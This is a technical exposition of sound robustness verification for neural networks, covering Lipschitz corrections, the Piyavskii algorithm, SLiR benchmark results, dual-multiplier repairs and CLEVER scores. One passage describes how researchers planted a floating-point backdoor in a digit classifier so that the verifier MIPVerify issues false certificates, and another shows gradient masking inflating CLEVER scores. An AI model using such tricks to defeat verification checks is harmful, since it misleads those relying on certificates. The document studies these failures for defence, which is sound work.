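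DeepG, a verifier from 2019, encloses each pixel's brightness between two lines. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, set out its steps. For a lower line, DeepG samples some angles and uses linear programming to find the line with the smallest average gap to the pixel's brightness, subject to the gap r(θ) being nonnegative at every sample. It then computes an upper bound L on how fast r can change. On any piece of the angle range with midpoint c and half-width w,

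r(θ) ≥ r(c) − Lw.

DeepG tightens these bounds by branch and bound until Lw is smaller than a chosen tolerance on the piece with the lowest bound. It then shifts the line by that piece's bound. The true minimum of r is at most r(c), so the bound is below it by no more than the tolerance.

Any division into pieces gives a valid bound, so Cohen and colleagues replace the repeated splitting with a fixed mesh that a graphics processor can evaluate all at once. They report speed-ups of up to 526 times with equivalent precision. Batten and colleagues fit several lines per pixel instead of one, each with its own correction, and settle up to 32 per cent more cases than earlier approaches. Extra parameters require more computation, since a grid of 301 points for one angle grows to about 90,000 for an angle and a scale factor.

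### The Piyavskii algorithm

SLiR uses the Piyavskii algorithm, which puts new samples where the upper bound on the function is highest. A uniform grid samples the low parts of the function as densely as its peaks.

Suppose the verifier has evaluated g at two neighbouring points, x₁ and x₂, and got z₁ and z₂. Starting from the first point, g can rise at most as fast as a line with slope L. Going back from the second point, it can rise no faster either. The two lines meet in a peak, or tooth, at

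x = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (z₂ − z₁)/(2L), with height (z₁ + z₂)/2 + L(x₂ − x₁)/2,

and g stays below both lines. The teeth between all neighbouring samples form a sawtooth curve above g. At each step, the algorithm evaluates g under the highest tooth and replaces that tooth with two lower ones. It stops when the highest tooth is within a tolerance of g, or after a fixed number of steps, and returns the height of the tooth. To bound a minimum from below, it turns the construction upside down.

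For the quartic on [−1.5, 1.5] with L = 8, the first few steps give these values:

| Points evaluated | Best value found | Height of highest tooth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the ends) | 0.19 | 11.44 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 5.75 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 3.51 |
| 7 | 1.51 | 3.03 |
| 9 | 1.51 | 2.51 |

Every number in the last column is a valid offset for a flat upper line, because the whole sawtooth is above q at every stage. Stopping early therefore only loosens the offset. The middle column gives the values an ordinary search would return.

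One of the two ways Kern and colleagues tighten the teeth is to allow a separate Lipschitz constant for each part of the interval. After five evaluations, for example, one of the highest teeth is between x ≈ 0.09 and x ≈ 0.80. The slope of q never exceeds 2.04 there, and using 2.04 instead of 8 lowers the tooth from 3.51 to 1.40. The algorithm can then ignore that part, because q reaches 1.51 elsewhere.

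The second improvement tightens the bound on f(x) − mx, whose Lipschitz constant is usually taken to be that of f plus |m|. Kern and colleagues instead draw the lines for f and then subtract mx from them. This gives a tighter line on one side of each tooth and the same line on the other. The highest point of the bound can then be at an end of the interval, so the algorithm also checks both ends.

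### Envelopes built once

Slope tuning changes the function f(x) − mx at every step, so a verifier that used any of these methods directly would have to repeat the proof each time. SLiR avoids this by building a piecewise-linear envelope before tuning starts.

SLiR first approximates the activation function with straight segments, each as long as possible within an error tolerance of 10⁻⁴. This stage uses ordinary numerical routines from the SciPy library, which don't prove a bound on the error. SLiR then runs the Piyavskii algorithm on each segment for up to 1,000 steps to get a proved bound, and shifts the segment up by that bound so that it lies above the function. It shifts a second set of segments down to lie below the function.

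From then on, SLiR uses the upper envelope instead of f to compute upper offsets. Each new slope requires evaluations only at the segment endpoints. The offset is valid for f because f never exceeds the envelope. One pair of envelopes can also serve all the neurons in a layer if it covers the widest range of inputs that any of them can receive. The number of proofs then depends on the number of segments instead of the number of neurons.

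### How many images SLiR certified

Kern and colleagues tested SLiR on convolutional networks trained by Paulsen and Wang. The networks covered six activation functions and two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They took 100 images per network, skipped any that the network misclassified, and allowed each input number to change by up to 8/255 on MNIST and 1/255 on CIFAR-10. The "no attack" column counts the images for which a gradient-based attack found no adversarial example, so no sound verifier could certify more. The α-CROWN column gives results after slope tuning. A dash means the tool does not support the activation function or failed on it.

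| Network | No attack | SOL | LinSyn | Example-guided | α-CROWN | SLiR, untuned | SLiR, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AtanSq | 88 | – | – | 16 | 3 | 18 | 25 |
| MNIST, GELU | 92 | 73 | 72 | 70 | 70 | 72 | 75 |
| MNIST, LiSHT | 95 | – | – | 11 | 9 | 81 | 86 |
| MNIST, LogLog | 85 | 24 | 23 | – | – | 23 | 32 |
| MNIST, Mish | 92 | – | – | 28 | 6 | 63 | 66 |
| MNIST, Swish | 86 | 76 | 76 | 74 | 47 | 76 | 76 |
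| CIFAR-10, AtanSq | 59 | – | – | 14 | 3 | 15 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 60 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10, LiSHT | 56 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, LogLog | 39 | 27 | 27 | – | – | 26 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, Mish | 60 | – | – | 19 | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, Swish | 61 | 24 | 23 | 23 | 5 | 23 | 23 |

Before tuning, SLiR certifies almost exactly as many images as LinSyn and SOL where all three work, so the envelopes lose little precision. Tuning then certifies up to nine more images per network. SLiR's largest lead over the next-best tool, 86 images against 11, is on LiSHT, where LinSyn and SOL have no results. That lead mostly reflects how loose the remaining tools' lines are for an unfamiliar function. On CIFAR-10 with Swish, SOL certified one more image than SLiR.

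Tuning made SLiR about nine times slower, raising its running time for all the GELU images on MNIST from 647 seconds to 5,794. Tuned α-CROWN took 3,488 seconds on the same images, the example-guided method 183, and LinSyn 1,345, though Kern and colleagues had to replace one of LinSyn's software libraries, which may have affected its speed. Running LinSyn afresh at each of the 40 tuning steps would take about 15 hours. On Mish, which α-CROWN breaks into many elementary operations, SLiR was both tighter and faster than α-CROWN, taking 6,213 seconds on MNIST compared with 16,172.

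Kern and colleagues also tested SLiR with parts switched off. Replacing the improved Piyavskii algorithm with the standard one reduced the number of certified images across the six MNIST networks only from 360 to 356. Allowing a wider range of slopes during tuning reduced the total to 340. As in the SOL experiments, extra precision in the offsets made little difference to the number of certificates.

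Three further digit classifiers, each with six layers of 500 neurons, allow a direct comparison between envelopes and exact critical points. All results are after tuning:

| Activation | Certified with envelopes | Certified with exact points | Time with envelopes | Time with exact points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 31 | 33 | 5,942 s | 4,966 s |
| Tanh | 21 | 21 | 11,364 s | 4,953 s |
| ELU | 64 | 64 | 7,137 s | 4,730 s |

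The exact formulas cut the running time for tanh by more than half, because an envelope with many segments has many ends to check. They add only two certificates, both for sigmoid. α-CROWN, which has hand-made lines for sigmoid and tanh, was faster than either version of SLiR. It certified 33 images in 3,185 seconds for sigmoid and 20 images in 3,579 seconds for tanh.

### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

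A Lipschitz correction is only as sound as its constant, and a search for L errs on the low side.

Suppose a verifier estimates L for the quartic by computing its slope at −1, 0 and 1. The slope is 0.5 at all three points, so the estimate is 0.5, but the true value is 8. The verifier then samples q at −1.5, 0 and 1.5, where the largest value is 0.1875. With h = 1.5, the correction is 0.375 and the offset is 0.5625. The verifier therefore computes a smallest margin of 0.4375 for 1 − q(x) and issues a false certificate. With the correct L, the correction is 6 and the verifier returns "unknown".

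The Lipschitz constant of a standard activation function only has to be derived once. For GELU it is about 1.129, so it would be a mistake to assume 1 because GELU resembles ReLU. If the derivative has a formula, interval arithmetic can compute a safe constant automatically. For the quartic, it bounds |−4x³| by 13.5 and |4x| by 6, which with the constant term gives L = 20. This is 2.5 times the smallest valid constant, which makes the correction 2.5 times larger than necessary. LinSyn doesn't need the constant because dReal works from the function's formula, but its lines then depend on dReal being correct.

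Some functions, such as √x on [0, 1], have no Lipschitz constant. The slope of √x grows without limit as x approaches zero, so no grid is fine enough for this correction. SLiR instead uses an exact formula for the square root. For a positive slope m, the only interior candidate is x = 1/(4m²).

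## Numerical searches in which every iterate gives a valid bound

The searches described so far look for an extreme value of x, so a verifier has to correct their results before using them. It can avoid the correction by searching for a good proof instead of a bad input. Take the quartic q(x) = −x⁴ + 2x² + 0.5x again. For every number a greater than 1,

q(x) = t(a) − (x² − a)² − 2(a − 1)(x − 1/(8(a − 1)))², where t(a) = a² + 1/(32(a − 1)).

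Anyone can check this by multiplying out the right-hand side. Squares are never negative, so q(x) ≤ t(a) for every x, and t(a) is a valid offset for a flat upper line. Gradient descent can now look for the a with the smallest t(a). Starting from a = 2, with steps of 0.1 times the gradient, it gives:

| Step | a | Offset t(a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4.031 |
| 1 | 1.603 | 2.622 |
| 2 | 1.291 | 1.774 |
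| 3 | 1.070 | 1.592 |
| 4 | 1.498 | 2.307 |

The fourth step overshoots, but its offset of 2.307 is still above the true maximum of 1.515. The verifier keeps the smallest offset found so far, 1.592, and can stop after any step. Gradient ascent on x, starting from −1, settled at 0.517 and led to a false certificate.

More generally, let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in a proof, B(θ) for the lower bound that the proof gives on the margin, and μ for the true minimum margin. For every admissible θ and every allowed input x,

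B(θ) ≤ μ ≤ margin at x.

A verifier searches over θ to raise the left side, and an attack searches over x to lower the right side. If the verifier's search goes badly, it returns "unknown" where a better θ might have given a certificate. A poor search over x can miss an adversarial example, so certifying a network on the basis of a failed attack is unsound.

A program that searches over proofs has to keep θ admissible, meaning within the range where the proof works. At a = 0.9, which is outside that range, the formula for t(a) gives 0.4975. This is far too low, because 2(a − 1) is negative and the last term adds to the bound instead of subtracting from it.

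### Bisection for a tangent point

When the input interval [l, u] crosses zero, CROWN's upper line for tanh starts at the left end of the curve and touches it again at a point d ≥ 0, which Zhang and colleagues find by binary search. This point solves

(tanh d − tanh l)/(d − l) = 1 − tanh² d,

where the right-hand side is the slope of tanh at d. On [−1, 2] the solution is about 0.4583.

An approximate d is good enough if the verifier draws the tangent at d and checks that it is not below tanh at −1. To the right of zero, tanh curves downwards, so a tangent drawn there stays above it, including at 0. Between −1 and 0, tanh curves upwards, so it lies below the straight line joining its values at those two points. A tangent that is high enough at −1 is therefore high enough everywhere from −1 upwards.

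At d = 0.5, the tangent's height at −1 is −0.718. This is above tanh(−1) = −0.762, so the line is valid. At d = 0.4 the height is −0.818, so the line is invalid. Bisection from the bracket [0, 2] proceeds like this:

| Midpoint | Tangent's height at −1 | Valid? | New bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.078 | yes | [0, 1] |
| 0.5 | −0.718 | yes | [0, 0.5] |
| 0.25 | −0.930 | no | [0.25, 0.5] |
| 0.375 | −0.840 | no | [0.375, 0.5] |
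| 0.4375 | −0.782 | no | [0.4375, 0.5] |
| 0.46875 | −0.751 | yes | [0.4375, 0.46875] |

The right end of the bracket always gives a valid line, so a program that returns it is sound however early it stops. The left end never gives a valid line, and the midpoint, which textbook bisection returns, gives one only if it happens to fall on the valid side of the solution. Even rounding the solution to 0.458 gives a line that is 0.0003 too low at −1.

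Which end is safe depends on how the program turns d into a line. Zhang and colleagues' formulas don't draw the tangent at d. They take the slope of tanh at d and run a line with that slope through the left end of the curve. With the exact d the two lines are identical, but with an approximate d they are not:

| Line | d = 0.4 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent to tanh at d | 0.056 too low | valid |
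| Through the left end, with the slope of tanh at d | valid | 0.044 too low |
| Through the left end and the curve's point at d | 0.0012 too low | 0.0006 too low |

The second line needs a slope at least as steep as the exact one. Since tanh flattens to the right of zero, d must not exceed its exact value. Neither end of the bracket is safe for the third line, because the exact d makes that line steepest. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which end to use, so a programmer who combines their formula with the safe end for a tangent would get an invalid line every time. Alternatively, a program can take only the slope from the search and compute the offset from a complete candidate set, which makes both ends safe.

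If d lies beyond u, the upper line should join the two ends of the curve. But if u is 0.46 and the bracket is [0.4375, 0.46875], the safe right end is beyond u even when the true d is not. In that case the joining line would be slightly too low. The program should join the ends of the curve only if the left end of the bracket is beyond u. Otherwise it can use the tangent at the right end, which remains valid.

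auto_LiRPA, the library on which α,β-CROWN runs, uses precomputed tangent points, so it doesn't have to repeat the search for every neuron. A table like this is sound only if the program rounds each lookup in the safe direction. Suppose the table has an entry for every hundredth and a neuron's interval starts at −1.004. The tangent for −1.00 is about 0.0016 too low at −1.004. The tangent for −1.01 is valid, because a line that stays above the curve on a longer interval also does so on a shorter one.

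A verifier can also avoid root finding. Another bound-propagation library, boundlab, uses the smaller of the slopes of tanh at the two ends of the interval. On [−1, 2] that is the slope at 2, about 0.071. Tanh is at least this steep throughout the interval, so a line with this slope through the right end of the curve stays above it. But this bound is looser than CROWN's. At the midpoint of the interval, its value is 0.858, compared with 0.463 for CROWN's.

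### Tuning slopes by gradient descent

On [−1, 2], the tangent at any d between 0.4583 and 2 is a valid upper line. Some of these tangents are lower on the left and others on the right, and the rest of the network determines which one gives the best bound on the margin. α-CROWN therefore tunes such choices together by gradient descent.

ReLU shows how this works. On an interval that crosses zero, αx is a valid lower line for any slope α between 0 and 1. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the margin

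0.8 + ReLU(x) − 0.5 ReLU(x + 1).

The second neuron's input is never negative, so its output is x + 1. The margin simplifies to 0.3 + ReLU(x) − 0.5x, which is never less than 0.3. If the verifier replaces ReLU(x) with αx, the lower bound is

0.3 − |α − 0.5|.

CROWN's rule sets α = 1 here, which gives a bound of −0.2, so the verifier returns "unknown". Starting from that slope, gradient steps of 0.1 give bounds of −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The third bound is positive, so the verifier can issue a certificate without finding the best slope, 0.5. Overshooting to a slope of 0.3 would also have given a bound of 0.1.

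If the margin is instead 1.8 + ReLU(x) − 1.5 ReLU(x + 1), it simplifies to 0.3 + ReLU(x) − 1.5x. At x = 1 it is −0.2, so no certificate should exist. At α = 1 the verifier's bound is also −0.2. But the gradient points towards larger slopes, and if the program lets α rise to 1.5, the computed bound becomes 0.3. This bound is false because the line 1.5x is above ReLU for positive x.

The program can prevent this by resetting any slope above 1 to 1 and any slope below 0 to 0 after each step, or by recomputing the offset. For slope 1.5, the smallest value of ReLU(x) − 1.5x on [−1, 1] is −0.5, so the correct lower line is 1.5x − 0.5, and the bound returns to −0.2. SLiR recomputes the offset, so any slope gives a valid bound. Kern and colleagues still restrict the slopes, but only to help the optimiser converge.

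When a verifier has several rival classes to rule out, Kern and colleagues tune one set of slopes to reduce the sum of the violations. The slopes may give a tighter bound for one class than for another, but each bound is valid on its own. Bounds on the inputs of hidden neurons are also valid individually, so the verifier can combine bounds found with different slopes. If one tuning step proves that a neuron's input is at least −1.2 and another proves that it is at most 0.8, the verifier can use the interval [−1.2, 0.8].

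auto_LiRPA's bounds are differentiable with respect to the network's own weights too, so a developer can use them in training to make a network easier to certify. Changing the weights changes the network, however, so the verifier needs to compute the certificate again for the final weights.

### Weak duality

Once a verifier has replaced every activation function with two lines, it can find the smallest possible margin by solving a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. The variables are the neurons' values, and the lines give the inequalities. According to Kern and colleagues, CROWN's backward procedure gives the same bound as a standard linear-programming solver under mild conditions, and is much faster. Verifiers that do call a solver rely on a theorem called weak duality.

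Write the problem as

minimise c·x subject to Ax ≥ b and x ≥ 0.

Its dual problem has one variable, or multiplier, for each inequality in Ax ≥ b:

maximise b·y subject to Aᵀy ≤ c and y ≥ 0.

A point is feasible if it satisfies all the constraints of its problem. Weak duality states that if x and y are feasible, then b·y ≤ c·x. The proof takes one line:

b·y ≤ (Ax)·y = x·(Aᵀy) ≤ x·c.

The first inequality holds because Ax ≥ b and y ≥ 0, and the last holds because Aᵀy ≤ c and x ≥ 0.

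Every feasible y therefore gives a lower bound on the smallest value of c·x, so a solver that stops early with a feasible y still gives a valid bound. If the solver's x is feasible but not optimal, c·x is too high to be a lower bound, like the result of an attack. A verifier should therefore take its bound from the multipliers y, not from the objective value at x.

For example, the minimum of 2x subject to 3x ≥ 1, with x between 0 and 1, is 2/3, at x = 1/3. The multiplier y must satisfy 3y ≤ 2, and the bound equals y, so the best feasible multiplier is also 2/3.

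Solvers work in floating-point arithmetic and accept small violations of the constraints, commonly up to about one millionth. As an exaggerated example, suppose the solver returns y = 0.67. Then 3y is 2.01, which exceeds the limit of 2 by 0.01, and the bound of 0.67 is higher than the true minimum. If the margin is 2x − 0.668, the verifier computes a smallest margin of 0.002 and issues a certificate, but the true smallest margin is about −0.0013.

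### Repairing approximate multipliers

In 2004, Arnold Neumaier and Oleg Shcherbina published a repair that works for any multipliers, provided that each variable has a proved range. Let r = c − Aᵀy be the residual. For any y ≥ 0 and any feasible x,

c·x ≥ c·x − y·(Ax − b) = b·y + r·x.

The verifier doesn't know which x is optimal, but it can use the smallest value of r·x over the ranges of the variables. This is easy to compute, because each variable takes one end of its range, depending on the sign of its residual. In the example, the residual is 2 − 3y:

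| Multiplier y | Residual | Smallest value of residual × x on [0, 1] | Valid bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.66 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 0.67 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.66 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

For the returned multiplier of 0.67, the valid bound is 0.66. The smallest margin in the false certificate becomes −0.008, so the verifier returns "unknown". If the solver returns a slightly negative multiplier, the verifier sets it to zero first. With this repair, every y, even a poor one, gives a valid bound, as long as the program also rounds its own arithmetic in the safe direction.

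*Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming*, by Steffy and Wolter, shows that the repair loosens the bound in proportion to the residuals and the variables' ranges. If 2,608 variables each have a residual of one millionth and never exceed 10 in size, the correction is at most about 0.026. But if a variable with a negative residual has no upper limit, the bound is minus infinity. Of the paper's 59 test problems, 31 lacked some limits. Verifiers have the limits they need, since bound propagation has already computed an interval for every neuron, but the repair is invalid if one of those intervals is wrong.

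When limits are missing, Steffy and Wolter move the multipliers back into the feasible region by mixing them with a point well inside it. In the example, mixing 98 per cent of 0.67 with 2 per cent of 0.5 gives y = 0.6666, which is feasible and needs no limit on x. The conditions for their method held on 57 of the 59 problems. Keil, in *Verified Linear Programming*, describes Christian Jansson's alternative, which repeatedly tightens the dual constraints slightly and solves the problem again until the result is provably feasible. Jansson's method reduces to Neumaier and Shcherbina's formula when all the limits are finite. *Rigorous Outer Bounds with the Dual Simplex Algorithm in Tableau Form* warns that such bounds can still be far from the optimum when the problem is ill-conditioned, meaning that small changes in its numbers greatly change the solution.

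Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues, in *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*, found sign errors in two of the formulas that Neumaier and Shcherbina printed for this repair. On a small investment problem with a minimum of −18,000, the printed version gave an invalid lower bound of −3,022.57, while the corrected version gave −18,962.81. On a related problem with a minimum of about 14,667, the printed version gave −30,333, which is valid but too loose to be useful.

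Guilbeau and colleagues noticed the errors only because their own optimisation program produced contradictory results. They list more than 30 works that cite the original paper, none of which had reported a problem. The signs are easy to confuse because solvers differ in the sign they give to multipliers. In the example above, adding 3y to 2 instead of subtracting it gives a residual of 4.01. The smallest value of 4.01x on [0, 1] is 0, so the repair would leave the false bound of 0.67 unchanged.

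### False answers from real solvers

Early complete verifiers used solvers without such a repair. In *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) name Reluplex and Planet, which used the free solver GLPK, and Sherlock, which used the commercial solver Gurobi. A floating-point solver can wrongly report that a set of inequalities has no solution. If those inequalities describe an adversarial example, the verifier issues a false certificate. Yang and colleagues add that Sherlock's developers found several false results from Reluplex in 2018 and traced them to its floating-point linear programming.

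Yang and colleagues' results contain a contradiction that they don't discuss. They ran Reluplex on one network with and without extra bounds on the hidden neurons, which should change its speed but not its answers. For one input at distance 0.05, Reluplex reported an adversarial example after 1,236 seconds without the extra bounds, and reported that none existed after 442 seconds with them. At least one of these answers, or its entry in the table, is wrong. Running the network on the reported adversarial example would show whether it was real. There is no similar check for an answer that none exists unless the solver also supplies its multipliers.

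In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) deliberately made MIPVerify give false answers. MIPVerify is a complete verifier for ReLU networks that uses mixed-integer linear programming. It gives each undecided ReLU an integer variable for whether it is on or off, and the solver uses branch and bound over these variables, solving a linear program at each stage. Before the main search, MIPVerify computes limits on each neuron's input and fixes the neuron's output at zero if the upper limit is zero or less. An invalid limit at this stage can therefore remove part of the network's behaviour from the problem.

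The simplest network in the attack has one input x between 0 and 1 and a neuron that receives

ωB − ω + 1,

where ω is a huge weight and B is the output of an earlier neuron. For x up to 0.5, B is exactly 1, so the sum is 1 and the network gives one answer. For larger x, B falls below 1, the sum becomes negative, ReLU returns 0 and the network gives the other answer. But double-precision arithmetic can't represent every whole number above 2⁵³. If a program adds 1 to ω before subtracting ω, the 1 can disappear, and the neuron appears to be off for every input. The deployed network adds the 1 last, so it gets the right sum. The order inside a solver is hard to control.

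Zombori and colleagues chose 500 random values for the weight that determines how steeply B falls, and combined each with 17 values of ω from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰. They used MIPVerify to check whether x = 0.75 had an adversarial example anywhere in the input range. There was always one, but with each of three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK), MIPVerify reported that there was none for all 8,500 combinations.

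A weight of 2⁵⁴ is easy to notice, so they also spread it over 20 or 50 extra layers as a product of ordinary-looking weights. With 50 layers, the weights average about 2.1. These networks fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers in every test with ω above 2⁵⁴, and in 92 to 99 per cent of tests with ω equal to 2⁵⁴.

They then built the same switch into an existing digit classifier as a backdoor. The top left pixel is black in every test image. If it is made brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network adds one to the digit it would have predicted. Every test image therefore has an adversarial example within distance 0.1. MIPVerify, using Gurobi, reported an adversarial error of 4.38 per cent at that distance, the same as for the original classifier. The correct figure was 100 per cent, so every certificate it issued for the altered network was false.

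Zombori and colleagues' defence adds a tiny random change to each weight before verification. A relative change of up to 10⁻⁹ left the original classifier's accuracy and its 4.38 per cent adversarial error unchanged. But the two huge weights no longer cancel. They differ by far more than 1, and in about half of the altered copies this difference switches the backdoor off permanently. In one copy where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify found it for 98.3 per cent of the test images. Zombori and colleagues describe this as a defence against their particular attack and expect that others are possible. Outward rounding at every step would be a more general defence. For ω = 10¹⁷, it gives a range of 0 to 16 for ω + 1 − ω, which includes the correct value, 1.

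These results for Reluplex (2017) and MIPVerify (2019) no longer describe the leading tools. Kern and colleagues (2026) describe modern verifiers as using the backward procedure instead of standard linear-programming solvers, so solver tolerance no longer affects their bounds. However, those verifiers still use floating-point arithmetic, and some complete verifiers still call solvers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) lists solver heuristics that may break soundness among the main disadvantages of complete methods.

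### Sums of squares and semidefinite programs

The formula for q at the start of this section is a sum-of-squares certificate, which proves that t(a) − q(x) is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For larger polynomials, a program can find the squares by semidefinite programming, which resembles linear programming but also requires a matrix of variables to be positive semidefinite (to have no negative eigenvalues). Weak duality holds for these problems too. Zhang and colleagues mention an early semidefinite method, which in 2018 could certify only ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

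Semidefinite solvers also return approximate answers. Suppose one reports that q never exceeds 1.5147, and supplies the squares

(x² − 1.118)² + 0.236(x − 1.059)².

The reported bound is false, since the maximum of q is about 1.51475. Multiplying out the squares and subtracting their sum from 1.5147 − q(x) leaves a residual of about 0.000106 − 0.000152x, whose smallest value on [−1.5, 1.5] is about −0.000122. Since the squares can't be negative, q is at most 1.5147 + 0.000122, or about 1.51482, on that interval. This is the same repair as for linear programs, except that q needs an upper bound, so the verifier subtracts the residual's smallest value instead of adding it.

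The solver's matrix may also have a slightly negative eigenvalue, so that the expression it represents is not quite a sum of squares. For a quartic, that expression is z·Qz, where Q is the matrix and z is the vector (1, x, x²). If the verifier can prove that no eigenvalue of Q is below −10⁻⁷, then z·Qz is at least −10⁻⁷ times the squared length of z. On [−1.5, 1.5] the squared length is at most 1 + 2.25 + 5.0625 = 8.3125, so raising the upper bound by another 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ is enough. Without a limit on x, the squared length has no upper bound and this correction fails. The proof then requires a matrix that is exactly positive semidefinite, which the verifier can sometimes get by rounding the entries to fractions and checking the result in exact arithmetic.

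## Estimating a network's sensitivity with gradients and power iteration

The verifiers described so far compute new bounds for every input they check. A Lipschitz constant for the whole network has to be computed only once, and each certificate then takes a single comparison per rival class. Let g be the margin between the network's answer and a rival class, and let L be a Lipschitz constant for g. For any input x within distance r of x₀,

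g(x) ≥ g(x₀) − L‖x − x₀‖ ≥ g(x₀) − Lr.

The margin therefore stays positive whenever g(x₀) > Lr, and the certified radius is g(x₀)/L. Numerical searches for L err by underestimating it, which makes this radius too large. For example, an estimate half as large as the true constant doubles the radius.

L must limit how fast the margin can change. If it only limits how fast the outputs as a whole can change, measured by Euclidean distance, the margin can change up to √2 times as fast, because one output can fall while the other rises. The radius is then g(x₀)/(√2 L), as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks built for this kind of certificate, gives it.

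### CLEVER's sampled gradients

The CLEVER score was an attempt in 2018 to get a radius for networks too large for exact methods. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from the fact that the smallest L for a ball around x₀ is the largest gradient norm anywhere in the ball. For Euclidean distance this is the gradient's ordinary length. If each pixel can change independently, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. They estimate the maximum as follows:

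1. Draw 1,024 random points in a ball of radius 5, compute the gradient of the margin at each, and keep the largest norm.
2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, and the fitted end is the estimate of L.
4. Divide the margin by the estimate, and cap the result at 5, because gradients inside the ball give no information about inputs outside it.

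The upper end of the fitted curve can lie above every sampled gradient, so it is a better estimate than the largest of them. Weng and colleagues tested the fit, and it passed for nearly all images. But the test only compares the curve with the maxima that the program found. A steep region too small for any sample to hit changes neither the maxima nor the fit.

High dimensions make this worse. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a point drawn uniformly from the ball has a chance of 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, of lying within 4.95 of the centre. All 512,000 samples therefore land more than 4.95 from the centre, whereas attacks changed these networks' classifications at average distances below 0.3.

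Some of the paper's own scores are false if read as certificates. For 15 to 25 per cent of images, depending on the target class, the score on Inception-v3, a large image classifier, was higher than the distance at which an attack had succeeded. For two other large networks the share was at most 4 per cent. Weng and colleagues note that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small. It was larger on one small CIFAR-10 network, where the average score against the most likely rival class was 0.599 and the attack had succeeded at an average distance of 0.262. An older method, which uses the slopes between pairs of sampled points, did far worse. On a small digit classifier with random target classes, it gave an average radius of 8.1, while the attack succeeded at an average distance of 1.83.

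### Goodfellow's staircase

Those failures can occur in ordinary networks. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed how to use gradient masking to make the error arbitrarily large. Gradient masking makes a network's gradients useless to an attacker without making the network more robust. Goodfellow's example rounds the input with a staircase function before passing it to an ordinary network.

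Suppose a network has one input x and margin 1 − 2x, and x₀ = 0. Its answer changes at x = 0.5. If the network first rounds x up to the next multiple of 1/255, its answer changes at almost the same place, x ≈ 0.498, but the margin is now flat except at the jumps. Every sampled gradient is then zero, so the estimate of L is zero and the score reaches its cap of 5.

CLEVER arguably doesn't apply to a staircase, which has no Lipschitz constant, so Goodfellow replaces the jumps with steep ramps, which do have one. If the ramps take up 10⁻¹² of each step and every pixel of a 784-pixel image goes through its own staircase, the chance that at least one of 512,000 samples lands on a ramp is about 0.04 per cent.

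Goodfellow also points out that masking can happen by accident, for example when a sigmoid is so close to 0 or 1 that its gradient rounds to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, and as Goodfellow notes in the abstract, its score is only an estimate of a bound. A user who gets a good score therefore can't tell whether the network is robust.

CLEVER's developers replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). They argued that the score is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input, and who can therefore run the network with the staircase in place but compute the gradient as if it were absent. They tried this on 100 photographs with a large classifier and two kinds of masking. The average score against the most likely rival class was 0.142 without masking, 0.102 with the input reduced to 3 bits per colour, and 0.115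 with JPEG compression, so masking no longer raised the score.

In the one-input example, this correction gives a gradient of −2 and a score of 1/2, which is much better than 5 but still above 0.498. Goodfellow had already conceded that a user who knows about the masking might be able to remove it. The reply doesn't help with masking that nobody has noticed, and the score is still an estimate.

The reply also proposes a second score, based on how fast the gradient changes. If b is the length of the gradient at x₀ and a is the largest spectral norm of the matrix of second derivatives in the ball, the margin at distance r is at least g(x₀) − br − ½ar². This bound is valid for the true a, but the program estimates a by sampling points and running power iteration at each one, and both steps can make the estimate too low.

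Proved bounds have since replaced CLEVER as a source of certificates. Weng and Zhang themselves later published CROWN. Other researchers adapted bound propagation to compute L over a ball, or trained networks whose L is small enough for a simple global bound to be useful.

### Multiplying the layers' norms

The simple global bound treats each layer separately. A linear layer with weight matrix M stretches the difference between two inputs by at most a factor of its spectral norm, and ReLU never increases a difference. The product of the spectral norms is therefore a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. For ordinary networks the product is far too large to certify anything.

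*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) trains networks so that the bound is useful. Its method, GloRo, adds one output to the classifier, equal to the highest value any rival class could reach, relative to the current answer, if the input moved by ε. When this output is the largest, the network abstains. Abstaining counts as a mistake during training, so the network learns large margins and small norms together. On CIFAR-10, the product of the norms was 15.8, and the true Lipschitz constant was at least 11.0.

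The product can therefore exceed the true constant by a factor of at most 1.44 on that network, and underestimating the norms could remove all of this slack. If each norm in a ten-layer network is 5 per cent too low, the product is 40 per cent too low and the radius is 1.67 times too large.

### Why power iteration errs low and Gram iteration errs high

GloRo computes the norms by power iteration. The program starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv (rescaled to length 1), and reports

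‖Mv‖ / ‖v‖.

Each multiplication by MᵀM turns v towards the direction that M stretches most, because the component of v in that direction grows relative to the rest. Power iteration evaluates the ratio ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ at one vector at a time. The spectral norm is the largest value of this ratio over all nonzero vectors, so the estimate can reach the spectral norm but never exceed it.

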